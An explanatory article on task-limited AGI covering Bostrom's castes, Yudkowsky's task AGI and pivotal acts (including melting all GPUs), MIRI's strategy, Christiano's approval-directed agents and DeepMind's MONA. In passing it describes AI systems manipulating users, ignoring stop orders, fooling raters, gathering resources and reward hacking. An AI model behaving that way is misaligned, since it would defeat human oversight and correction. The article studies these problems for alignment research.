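# Task-limited AGI: the proposals, and which organisations are pursuing them

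## What it means to limit an AGI to a task

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most kinds of cognitive work at about human level or above. A task-limited AGI would have the same breadth of ability, but its designers would build it to finish particular jobs that people set and then stop. The proposal comes from research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people responsible for them intend. Many researchers in that field worry that very capable systems with open-ended aims would gather resources and influence, because these help with almost any such aim. A system has less reason to do this if its job has an end.

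In this literature, a goal is an outcome that a system's choices steer towards; the word doesn't imply feelings or conscious wishes. "Agent" is harder to define. A standard 1995 textbook definition covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors, which would include a thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science and settled on a more demanding one, under which an agent is a system that can pursue complex goals across several domains with limited outside control. An AGI need not be an agent in that sense. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on the step from human-level to superhuman AI, treats it as theoretically possible to separate high cognitive ability from agency, so that a system could answer very hard questions without pursuing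 goals of its own.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorted advanced AI systems into four "castes" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading-group guide to the chapter on these castes, briefly defines each one, and its readers supplied some everyday examples.

An oracle only answers questions; a pocket calculator is a very narrow one. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next, as an industrial robot does. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be broad and very long-range. One reader suggested automated trading systems as a present-day example, and the guide points out that the term sounds grander than it is, since an AI that held an office job and made its own decisions would also qualify. *Superintelligence 16* quotes Bostrom's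 definition of a tool as a system not designed to show goal-directed behaviour. The reading group argued over the example of Google Maps, which works out a route but doesn't drive the car.

Bostrom thought the castes could all ultimately achieve the same things. Someone with an oracle could ask it for the steps that a genie would have taken, and then take them. The castes differ in the precautions they allow. A laboratory can seal off an oracle from the world far more easily than a genie, which has to act to be useful. Genies and sovereigns differ even less. A sovereign whose only aim was to do whatever people would have ordered a genie to do would behave like a genie.

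The reading-group guide proposes two scales underlying the castes: how far a system acts on a set of preferences, and how much say people continue to have in what it does. A genie scores high on both, and a task-limited AGI belongs in roughly the same place.

### What counts as a task

Bostrom's genie waits for orders, but the definition allows an order to be endless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, added a limit on Arbital, a reference site where he published many of his ideas on alignment. *Task-directed AGI* defines such a system as an AGI meant to follow a series of human orders, each limited in scope so that the system can fulfil it with bounded effort and resources.

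Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal or subgoal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" meets none of these conditions, because it includes paperclips anywhere, at any future date, and more effort always produces more of them.

Yudkowsky's favourite example, in Arbital's *Mild optimization*, is an order to paint one car pink. A system that treats the order as a task paints the car and stops. A system with the open-ended goal of making pink cars goes on to the next car and, in the extreme case, converts galaxies into pink cars.

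Limiting the order in space and time is fairly easy, because the car stands in one garage and the job can have a deadline of five o'clock. Limiting the effort is harder. Suppose the designers express the goal as a score, worth 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A system that maximises its *expected* score maximises the probability that a car is pink. That probability never quite reaches 1, because the camera might be faulty or the memory of having painted the car might be corrupt. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success ranks above a plan with a 0.999 chance, so the system has a reason to add another coat of paint. It also has a reason to paint a second car in case something happens to the first, even though having two pink cars scores no more than having one. If spending one more erg (a very small unit of energy) can always slightly improve the expected outcome, the system has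 a reason to spend all the energy it can reach.

So a ceiling on the score is not enough, because further effort must gain nothing under the rule the system uses to choose its plans. A rule that accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of a pink car appears to pass this test, and Yudkowsky tentatively counts it as a task. But it still permits wildly excessive plans, since they also meet the 0.95 threshold. Researchers have tried to prevent such plans with mild optimisation, which pursues a goal only as far as needed, and with impact measures, which penalise side effects.

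The limit must apply to the system's internal processes as well as to the task it is given. If some internal process improves memory efficiency "as far as possible", the AGI contains an open-ended goal even while it paints a single car. A bounded task can still be enormous. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) considers the task of painting every car on Earth pink, and asks what it would take for a system to *just* do that. The system must not paint everything that might conceivably be a car, or use cheap white paint under a pink lamp. It must not build a second AI that does the painting and then keeps going. If someone presses the abort button halfway through, any machines the system has built must stop too.

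### Four things a designer can limit

A bounded goal is only one way to limit an AGI. A designer can also restrict its power, domain or agency, and people arguing about "limited AI" often conflate several of these limits. The goal defines what would count as finished. Power covers the system's cognitive ability, computing resources and physical means. The domain is the range of subjects it can handle. Agency is how far it acts on the world without a person deciding in between.

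A system can have a narrow domain but an open-ended goal, like a chess program that tries to win as many games as possible. The program is harmless because it knows nothing about the world beyond the board and has no means of affecting it. An AGI ordered to paint one car is the opposite case, with broad knowledge and a goal it can finish within a day.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international group of AI scientists, describes AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and lists separate techniques for reducing each. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps this scheme and the same examples. A protein-folding system is highly intelligent in one field but has neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but little generality or intelligence.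 A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have both autonomy and intelligence, but the agenda rates its risk of escaping human control as negligible because it could only drive.

The three properties correspond roughly to agency, domain and power. None of them describes the system's goal, so a system could have all three in full and still accept only orders that can be completed. This is what Yudkowsky means by a task-directed AGI.

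Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do include goals in their own scheme, which grades agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy combines how much control a system has within its environment with how consequential that environment is, so the same model moves up the scale when someone connects it to new tools. Goal complexity measures how many steps, subgoals and trade-offs a goal involves, not how limited the goal is. Making paperclips forever could therefore rate lower than painting a car in a busy street by five o'clock without hurting anyone, which takes more planning but ends the same day.

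An AGI's goal and its power are also separable. In an early version of his definition, preserved in the edit history on LessWrong, Yudkowsky warns that "genie" is not a synonym for "limited AI", because an agent could be a genie purely by following orders, with no cap on its abilities. In *Limited AGI* (2017), he distinguishes capping a system's power, which means not running a dangerous search in the first place, from choosing its goal well, which means making sure that the search returns the right answer. He regards a task as a hybrid of the two, since a system that attempts only a bounded amount also needs only a bounded amount of power.

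Agency causes the most confusion. A commenter on Arbital observed that people who first hear "task AI" imagine something that does not act by itself, whereas Yudkowsky means an agent that may work quite independently until the task is done. An oracle, by contrast, has very little agency but may have an open-ended goal. *From AGI to ASI* warns that an oracle that aims to minimise its future prediction errors has an implicit incentive to make the world more predictable and to manipulate its users into asking easier questions.

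Of the four, domain may be the most awkward to restrict in a general system. Yudkowsky remarks that an AGI has no separate hand-made modules for thinking about cars and planes, so nobody can simply weaken one without affecting the other.

### What a task AGI is supposed to gain over a sovereign

Yudkowsky claims in Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* that a task AGI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign, and gives four reasons.

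The system can ask its user questions before and during the job. If there are two cars in the garage, it can ask which one the user means. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this helps only when the system recognises an ambiguity. *Superintelligence 15* adds a harder case: if the system is mistaken about what people value and has no indication of where the mistake lies, its description of a plan will not draw attention to the flaw. Bostrom had a similar doubt about the order to stop, which works when the failure is benign, but would be ignored by a genie that has come to treat its current command as its final goal.

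Designers can also cap the system's power. Painting a car does not take superhuman skill in every science, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. But giving the system a limited task does not by itself limit its power. Greater ability is useful for nearly any goal, so designers would have to block the tendency to seek it in many different parts of the system.

Another advantage is that the job ends. People can look at the painted car before they give another order, and the system has nothing left to pursue in the meantime. This advantage depends entirely on the effort condition, and capping the score at 1 is not enough to secure it.

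Finally, the designers have to specify less of human value. Yudkowsky's example is "cure cancer" without killing the patients or causing other bad side effects. Conveying that to a machine would be difficult, but perhaps simpler than conveying everything that people care about. Even for the pink car, the designers must specify some constraints, such as not running over bystanders and not choosing poisonous paint because it costs less.

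It is uncertain how much these four advantages would help. Yudkowsky describes limiting an AGI to tasks as reducing the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". In a discussion beneath the definition, he put the chance that a sovereign would be a lot harder to build at more than 50 per cent. He also allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything one specifies at all, and in keeping it that way as it changes itself. In that case, going from a task AGI to a sovereign would add perhaps 1 per cent to the difficulty, and the four advantages would hardly matter. He advised researchers to think about sovereigns first for a related reason, which is that people who begin with tasks may dismiss problems too early.

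He concedes that limiting an AGI to tasks creates a moral hazard. The makers of a sovereign face temptation mainly while they are building it, before they hold any special power over other people. Whoever controls a task AGI faces temptation continually, because they can give it a new order every day, and the next order may be to harm a rival. Bostrom raised the same objection to both genies and oracles, and noted that a sovereign could in principle be built to favour no person or group and to resist later attempts at capture. Better engineering does not remove the problem, because a bad user can do more with a system that follows orders more reliably.

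Researchers have proposed five different answers to the question of what to build. In the 2010s, Yudkowsky and MIRI favoured a task AGI that would carry out a "pivotal act", a single job that would keep others from building a dangerous AGI. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed agents that choose each action by what people would want or approve in the short term. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his organisation LawZero are working towards a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Advocates of tool AI and of narrow systems would limit a system's autonomy, generality or range of domains. MIRI now argues that nobody should build an AGI yet, even a limited one.

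## The case for an AGI that does one decisive job

Until the mid-2010s, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI were trying to design a sovereign, which they called a Friendly AI. He proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as its goal. Roughly, the system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and then act on it. By the end of 2017, MIRI was recommending a much more limited first system, a task AGI that would carry out a pivotal act, after which people could settle the hard questions about humanity's future.

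### Why MIRI stopped aiming for a sovereign

The change seems to have happened between late 2013 and early 2016. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript of a discussion with the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, Yudkowsky says he had never had much hope for approaching "a random AGI project". He was presumably still counting on people close to MIRI. The term "pivotal act" appeared on Arbital in 2015, according to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), a LessWrong post. In March 2016 Yudkowsky opened his list of unsolved problems in task AGI by saying that MIRI and related organisations had "recently become more interested" in sponsoring technical work on them.

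Eli Tyre, a LessWrong contributor, remembers an intentional switch around 2016, though he isn't sure of the date. He was commenting on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), in which the cryptographer Wei Dai revisits his disputes with Yudkowsky.

MIRI published little about why it changed. Dai attributes the change mainly to new evidence that alignment was technically hard. Tyre remembers a worry that deep learning was advancing without much insight into how thinking works, so AGI might arrive before anyone understood alignment well enough to trust a sovereign with the world. Both explanations are recollections from years later, but they fit what Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital. In *Moral hazards in AGI development*, he still wants a sovereign eventually, but rules it out as the *first* AGI because the safety problems are far more difficult.

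In the comments on *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubts that a task is the easier target. She argues that an agent's utility function, the ranking of outcomes it acts on, is a natural concept and probably has a short mathematical description. The word "undesirable" makes "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" much more complex than it sounds. Extrapolated volition might therefore be easier to specify than the strawberry task.

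Yudkowsky replied that this would work if humans had a utility function and somebody knew what it was. In practice, developers would have to infer what people want from data gathered while the system was still weak enough to be safe, then rely on that inference for options nobody had ever considered. A dangerous system could also fool the human raters. He thought CEV would be much harder to train into such a system than corrigibility, a readiness to accept correction and shutdown. The two disagree about which concepts are simple, and neither argument settles the question.

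### What makes an act pivotal

The task AGI plan needed a job that was both bounded and decisive. Painting a car is bounded, but it would have no effect on other AGI projects. Arbital's *Pivotal act* requires the action to make a large positive difference a billion years later. The word "pivotal" used to cover catastrophes too, until researchers needed a separate word for actions that secure a good outcome.

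A pivotal act has to change the outcome more or less by itself. Yudkowsky calls this a "guarded" term because he expects people to stretch it. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety, and an applicant wants to study how driverless lorries will affect employment. The applicant can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race each other to AGI. Each link might hold, but economic growth has many other causes, so the study would barely change the outcome.

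Arbital illustrates this with a deck of cards in which red aces stand for good superintelligences and black aces for bad ones. Someone keeps dealing until an ace turns up. Dealing 1 per cent more slowly changes nothing important. Raising the share of aces that are red from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal, whereas raising it from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal.

The most developed example is uploading. In this scenario, a genie is very good at engineering, but its designers have kept it from modelling human minds in any detail. Its operators order it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. They then upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, so a century of research takes less than four days. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but they would be working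 much faster than the rest of the world and would have time to check their work.

Arbital's other candidates include enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone alive today, and preventing hostile superintelligences from arising, even temporarily. Designing nanotechnology counts if it gives the operators a direct route to one of these. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market don't count. A world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies would be a borderline case.

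Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalls in the comments on Dai's post that her colleagues at MIRI applied the same standard. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, they told her the act had to be much bigger.

The best-known example, a more violent one, is to build self-replicating nanosystems that work in the open air and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. The wiki page *Pivotal act* traces it to a debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. According to Dai, Yudkowsky never had this task in mind and has kept the real one secret. Dai thinks melting the GPUs would fail anyway, since everyone would start building new ones the next day and the race would resume. He suspects the secret task has similar problems.

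Buying time can still be enough if somebody has a plan for using it. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* objects that people apply the term to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a six-year delay would qualify if a second plan needed exactly six years to succeed. Melting the GPUs would buy time for such a plan, but nobody has published one.

Yudkowsky considers finding a suitable act the central question in limited AI. It is easy to make an AI that is perfectly safe but achieves nothing decisive, and his examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. It is harder to find a decisive act that an AI could do without certain other abilities, so that it would be much safer to build. Most interesting jobs seem to need general abilities, and people still dispute whether a weaker system could do something pivotal.

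### Working backwards from a good outcome

MIRI published its fullest account of where a task AGI would fit in December 2017, as the strategic background to a fundraising appeal. MIRI (2017) works backwards from a good outcome, identifying the most likely way each step could come about, until it reaches something that people could do now.

In the good outcome, humanity works out which long-run future would be best for all sentient beings and brings it about. MIRI thought that people could say very little with confidence about what that future would be, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one vision of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Humanity would therefore first need a stable period in which decision-makers could develop better judgement and researchers might fully solve alignment for autonomous systems.

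Such a period can't begin while some AGI project might cause an existential catastrophe, because people would be making irreversible decisions under severe time pressure. MIRI calls this dangerous time the acute risk period. Ending it would require a technology powerful enough to remove the danger. MIRI thought several future technologies could do this and expected AGI to arrive first, but it did not name the others.

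The next step in the plan is to build a task AGI. MIRI reasoned that if anyone can use early AGI systems safely at all, a project should be able to have them automate "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks" that would be enough to end the acute risk period. MIRI expected alignment to be very difficult, and harder with each added ability, so the project should build a system with only the abilities these tasks require. MIRI called this a "minimal aligned AGI".

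Under the plan, the developers would need a large enough lead over their competitors to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. They would also need to understand in detail which problems each part of their system is working on, how it solves them, and how the parts interact. MIRI compared this to secure software, whose designers can give a simple account of why it has no unforeseen vulnerabilities. Developers of today's large neural networks can't give an account like that, because training produces the network's internal workings without anyone designing them.

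MIRI expected that most approaches to AGI could not be aligned afterwards without delays of several years, so it thought leading researchers would have to steer early towards designs that are relatively easy to understand and align. This was the last requirement in its plan, and the only one MIRI was working on. Its researchers studied gaps in the theory of reasoning and decision-making, and planned to share what they learned with the groups building AI.

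In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that the chain described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen in the world if things went well. Some readers had taken the whole chain for MIRI's own plan, but MIRI was not trying to develop AGI. The chain includes no estimate of how likely a good outcome is. MIRI considered it the most plausible of several routes and thought the less likely ones deserved some resources too.

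MIRI believed that only an "operationally adequate" project could be trusted with the central steps, and that no existing project qualified. An adequate project would have strong operational security, research closed to outsiders, and sufficient resources. It would also give heavy priority to alignment and think about failures as a security engineer does. MIRI also asked for "trustworthy command" and "a commitment to the common good", and Bensinger later explained both. Trustworthy command requires everyone in the chain of command to understand how difficult and dangerous alignment is. If the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project, the other leaders must be unable to interfere and unwilling to object. The commitment to the common good covers people alive today and the very long-term future, and it includes enough moral humility not to rush into every idea that sounds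 good.

Yudkowsky wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* on this subject in November 2017, according to its editor's note, but MIRI did not release it until May 2022. Bensinger said staff had repeatedly failed to produce a revised version they were happy with. Until its release, people running AGI projects had little guidance beyond the one-sentence list.

### What "minimal" means

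Other readers misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "*minimally* aligned AGI". They thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little alignment work as possible and then deploy the system immediately, or to keep the system weak instead of making it reliable. Bensinger answered that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and also give it as few capabilities as possible. A good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the system were much smarter than its makers intended. Fewer capabilities help because each one that developers have to align is another thing that can go wrong.

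Yudkowsky (2017), in *Minimality principle*, argues that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that will stop the next few AGIs from destroying the world six months later. He judges a plan by how much dangerous *thinking* the AGI must do to carry it out, so the plan that looks least risky from outside may not be the least dangerous. He would worry, for instance, about a system that searches every possible field for strategies to achieve an end. A safer design would normally search within one field. It would search across all fields only rarely and with the operators' permission, and the operators would check the results before going further.

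This affects how developers should impose the limit. A commenter on Bensinger's post asked whether developers could take a system with a known flaw that appears only at high capability and run it well below that level. The reply was that anyone who had to rely heavily on this with a first AGI would be in a really bad state. The more promising approach was to build a system that does not try to solve problems its makers don't want solved. A system that tries, and fails only because it has too little hardware, becomes dangerous as soon as somebody gives it more.

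Another commenter questioned, by analogy with arithmetic, whether a minimal AGI is possible. Anyone who can build a useful calculator understands arithmetic well enough to build a perfect one. If intelligence rests on a similarly simple algorithm, the first AGI might be extremely capable from the start. MIRI's plan assumes that general ability comes in degrees and that a developer can stop partway.

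Issa Rice, who compiles histories of AI safety organisations, asked how the minimal aligned AGI relates to the task AGI. One might be a kind of the other, or MIRI might want developers to build a minimal AGI first, use it to build a task AGI, and use the task AGI to prepare for a sovereign. In the second case, MIRI's plan would have grown from one stage to two and then to three, and Rice did not think MIRI had explained even the first change. He also asked which technologies could end the acute risk period and what the less likely routes to a good outcome were. Bensinger had already told him that some of these topics were sensitive and that MIRI had struggled to write about them in a way it felt comfortable publishing. Nobody replied to Rice's further questions in the thread.

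In its 2017 plan, MIRI proposed using task-directed systems to end the acute risk period, and said that this would require a minimal aligned AGI. The simplest reading is that both terms describe the same system, the first by its goals and the second by its abilities. Bensinger came close to confirming this in 2022, in the comments on *Six Dimensions*, when he summed up the same steps as using "limited task AGI" to keep humanity from killing itself with AGI and did not mention any intermediate system.

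### Who may choose the task

In *Moral hazards in AGI development*, Yudkowsky warns that a board set up to stop programmers from misusing a task AGI would face the same temptation and might be even less trustworthy than the programmers. He suggests that the AGI should carry out a task only if both groups agree, and that each group's veto must work in practice. If the overseers could have the technology rebuilt in a month so that it obeyed only them, the programmers' veto would be ineffective.

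This arrangement protects against one group seizing control, but it gives no say to anyone outside the two groups. *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023) says it is a misunderstanding to equate a pivotal act with using an AGI to take over the world, as many people have done. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a similar point under Dai's post, writing that uploading researchers or enhancing human intelligence doesn't sound much like taking over the world. He also saw an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising someone who is going to build a very powerful AI anyway on what to do with it. Ideally, that person would have as much legitimacy as possible, in his view.

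Taylor was less reassured, and read Yudkowsky's remarks on moral hazard as an admission that the plan involved a massive concentration of power. She also remembered that MIRI expected the first AGI to have a huge lead over its competitors, so that even a deliberately limited and inefficient system could do the job. Nobody would be able to resist people with a lead that large. She thought it unclear how far MIRI meant to carry out a pivotal act itself, partly because some of its research was confidential. Dai guesses that intentions varied among its staff, and that Yudkowsky was the keenest to take part personally.

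Tyre has answered the charge that even the task AGI plan amounted to seizing the world with a godlike AI. He says MIRI wanted the minimum power needed to do something otherwise impossible, and didn't intend to reshape the world beyond preventing dangerous AGIs. That is a real difference from a sovereign, but stopping every other AGI project would still take more power than any government has now.

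The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects to planning a pivotal act as well as to carrying one out. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) follows up an earlier argument that the planning is itself harmful, and that this harm might outweigh the act's benefit or even prevent the act from happening. Governments and rival laboratories that learned of such a plan would have good reason to race the planners or shut them down. Critch agrees that humanity needs a large change of direction, but he objects to getting all of it from one act by one agent, whether a person, an institution or an AI system. He prefers outcomes that many parties could bring about together, such as an "AI immune system" for the whole internet.

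One commenter replied to Critch that very little informed public discussion of AGI is candid as it is, and that a norm treating a large share of possible strategies as villainous would make people even less willing to say what they think. The commenter would be wary of such a norm even if Critch's processes were better than pivotal acts. This is a good reason to let people discuss pivotal acts, but it doesn't show that anyone should carry one out.

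A similar argument took place in the comments on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. One commenter thought that the idea of pivotal acts pushes people towards heroic plans, when heroism is rarely what makes a complex system safe. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe with many layers of defence. Commandos storming the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but nobody would design a safety system around them. The same commenter expected developers to do some alignment work for commercial reasons, though not necessarily enough. The opposing view was that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads to safety without some major deliberate action. Nobody can tell from general lessons about complex systems whether this case is an exception. The strength of the case for the layered approach depends heavily on whether small improvements add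 up before the first dangerous AGI arrives.

Dai's main objection is that a small team can't be confident it has found every safety problem, even if alignment turns out to be easy. Some problems are what he calls illegible, meaning that they are real but hard to notice or to explain to others. He is criticising MIRI's plan of about 2013 to build a sovereign, but he thinks most of his arguments also apply to the task AGI plan. A cautious team would never launch its system, which makes the plan pointless, and a team that launched anyway would be reckless. Dai cites cryptography, where protocols with published security proofs have been broken years later because the proofs rested on false assumptions, even though experts everywhere had an incentive to find mistakes. A secretive team in a hurry would get far less scrutiny. He considers it lucky that MIRI's ideas fell well short of working, because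 if they had *almost* worked, MIRI might well have destroyed the world.

He also objects that MIRI meant to build its own controversial philosophy into the system, although he thinks a task AGI would depend less on this. He adds that most of the world would not have trusted MIRI to go ahead, and he believes the plan inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. One reply disputes the last claim, arguing that Yudkowsky's warnings about superintelligence probably did more to attract competitors than any fear that MIRI would get there first.

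Steven Byrnes, another commenter, had always understood the argument for the plan to be that it was very bad but every alternative was worse. If so, Dai needs to show that an alternative would go better, not just list the plan's faults. Another reply argued that a large international project would have nearly all the same faults. It too would probably overlook hidden problems and put world-altering power within reach of a few people. On this view, the choice is between a project like MIRI's and nobody building superintelligence, and the question is whether the second option is feasible. Dai preferred to delay AI and invest in human intelligence first.

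A researcher who had spent years working towards a task AGI argued that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone is going to do it anyway, it might be right to build it first, provided one actually has a way to align it. The researcher added that many people overestimate the security of software they have written, but an expert can know that a system is secure against certain kinds of attack. Dai said he would think better of MIRI if, while pursuing its plans, it had said that nobody should build AGI, but he could not recall it doing so. He would in any case reject this case for building AGI first, because people tend to think of themselves as careful and their rivals as reckless. At a minimum, he wanted thousands of leading researchers to examine a design over years or decades, which is impossible for a team that depends on speed and secrecy.

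## The case for agents bounded by human approval

A task AGI stops because its job has an end, so somebody has to describe a job that ends. Paul Christiano would instead limit the system through human approval of each step and leave long-range planning to people. A company could use such a system for decades on a project with no set end, because the system would only choose the next step.

### How an act-based agent chooses

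Christiano calls these systems act-based agents, a name he credits to Yudkowsky. His definition on Arbital covers three designs. An approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of, an imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take, and a narrow value learner takes the action the user would prefer. All three rely on short-term preferences about means. For a chess player, wanting to castle might be a narrow preference. Wanting to win is broader, and wanting to live a fulfilling life is broader still. Christiano admits he doesn't know exactly what makes a preference narrow enough.

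Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an overseer, Hugh, who rates the actions of an agent, Arthur. Arthur might make billions of small decisions a second, far too many for Hugh to rate in person. Arthur can instead go by the rating Hugh would give if he had powerful computers, many assistants, a very long time to think about each decision and the benefit of hindsight. The resulting system could be much smarter than Hugh. Arthur could also advise Hugh on how to oversee it, or oversee a more powerful successor.

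Christiano's main argument for the approach is that it tolerates mistakes. A system needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. If its model of the user is slightly wrong, it will probably still ask what to do and avoid manipulating anyone, and people can correct the remaining errors over time. He pictures a huge crater of good-enough behaviours around the right one, so designers only have to land somewhere inside it. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* adds that the approach might let designers avoid some hard philosophical questions about rational agency, which MIRI's research agenda treated as central.

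The researcher Ryan Carey replied that the argument seems true of actions that resemble the ones people normally take. An agent that searches for the best action could still choose an extreme one, where the crater gives much less protection.

Christiano concedes that an act-based agent has only as much foresight as its user, so it acts wisely only if the user is wise. He thinks people could keep up by getting help from other act-based agents and delegating decisions to experts they trust. He also thinks it would be fine for a person to take days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds. He intended the arrangement to last, at most, until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than when he wrote.

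### The pseudo-genie argument

Around the end of 2015, in the comments on Arbital's definition of a task-directed AGI, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed whether such a system, or "genie", should consult its user. Christiano thought this would soon become impractical because the genie would need a person for every medium- or long-term decision. To make those decisions well, people would have to consult other AI systems, which would need human decisions of their own. The extra effort could therefore grow exponentially, when even a hundredfold increase would be hard to bear. He thought consultation would put the genie at an enormous disadvantage and add little safety.

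He proposed turning the genie into a "pseudo-genie" that seldom asks. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some genie behaves safely as long as it consults a human at certain points and gives the human chances to intervene.
2. Build a second system that works in the same way, except that at each of those points it contacts the human only with a small probability. The rest of the time it predicts the human's response and proceeds as if it had received that response.
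3. Whenever the prediction is accurate, the second system does what the genie would have done.
4. The second system can therefore fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or if the original genie would have failed catastrophically too.

Christiano calls this conclusion his weak claim. It isn't very reassuring by itself, since even the best predictor makes mistakes. His strong claim is that if the human behaves sensibly, a catastrophe requires either a prediction that is *obviously and badly* wrong or a failure of the original genie. He sets aside one exception, in which the AI might come to believe that it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the human, and so predict very strange instructions.

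The strong claim depends on Christiano's view that ordinary prediction errors are fairly harmless. A system that misjudges its user does something the user didn't quite want. The catastrophes that worry alignment researchers require a system to pursue an alien goal competently, and he saw no reason why misreading a person would usually lead to that.

Yudkowsky thought that predicting people was the harder problem. He compared it with asking a cautious genie to make a burrito. The genie could avoid unnecessary side effects and report any large effects it expected, so that people could check them. It would not need to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. Christiano doubted that designers could specify "avoid harm" without having the system predict what its user would regard as harmful. If he is right, a genie needs much of the same predictive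 ability as an act-based agent and loses most of its advantage.

Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the weak claim with conditions. After 99 predicted consultations, the real user would not know what happened in them and might respond differently to the hundredth. The conversion must also not give the system new ways to optimise against its user. He expected that most genies worth building would be unable to predict people reliably at the most critical moments, so the conversion would fail at the third step. He agreed that if a genie could predict that well, turning it into a pseudo-genie would probably take much less work than building the genie had.

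Yudkowsky had more doubts about the strong claim. In his example, a human can look inside ten barrels and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The human considers this an absurd mistake, although it was a reasonable inference from the data. Yudkowsky worries that human values may also produce new cases that earlier answers don't settle, and he sees this as the reason to keep real people involved.

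Small errors could also add up. Suppose people make some vital remark in about one round of instructions out of a hundred. A system that always predicts the most likely response would never supply the remark, because silence is the most likely response in any single round. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that the human would almost certainly speak up by the hundredth round, so silence would then be a large and noticeable error. But there might be no final round, only a gradual decline over a million predicted rounds. Sampling responses according to their probability would avoid the simplest version of this problem, though the system would still need to estimate those probabilities accurately.

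### Approval by mistake

An approval-directed system might be unsafe even if it predicted approval perfectly. Yudkowsky expected that such a system, under pressure to find highly rated proposals, might find one that its user would mistakenly approve and that would kill the user.

This is a serious objection to act-based agents as a complete design, but it does not refute the weak claim. If the original genie would have made the same proposal to the same user, the genie was already unsafe, and Christiano's second condition covers the case. Christiano described the pseudo-genie as about one step in ten of his approach. He had also already allowed that something might go wrong if a system optimised its plans to avoid being classified as objectionable, though he thought this should never happen. Yudkowsky predicted that he would keep finding such flaws, that Christiano would keep adding layers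 to remove them, and that neither would convince the other.

The objection becomes more pressing when developers train a system on ratings. Training is a search for behaviour that gets high ratings, so designers can't easily promise to avoid such a search. Experiments can show how the failures arise, but Yudkowsky warned in a related Arbital discussion that they might not settle the argument. One side could say that better predictive ability would fix a simple learning system's bad behaviour, while the other could discount good behaviour because the test cases resembled the training cases too closely.

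### Training an agent one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, puts part of Christiano's idea into practice. It presents "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" as a defence against reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward for behaviour that its designers would not want if they understood it. The paper cites Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar target.

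The concern is reward hacks that take several steps, where an early action lets a later one earn more reward. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward. That fails if nobody recognises the behaviour as bad, and a plan spread over many steps is often harder to recognise as bad than a single action.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise the sum of its current and future rewards, sometimes giving later rewards less weight. At step *i*, it maximises the expected value of *r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ and so on to the end of the episode, where γ is the discount factor. An action with no immediate benefit can therefore be worth taking if it leads to a later reward.

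MONA removes every term after the first and adds a rating from an overseer. The system maximises *r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ, where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Developers run the system through whole episodes, then split the records into single steps. They add the approval score to each step, unless the reward already includes it, and apply a standard training update. The system can still take steps whose benefits come much later, but it learns to take them because the overseer can see that they will help.

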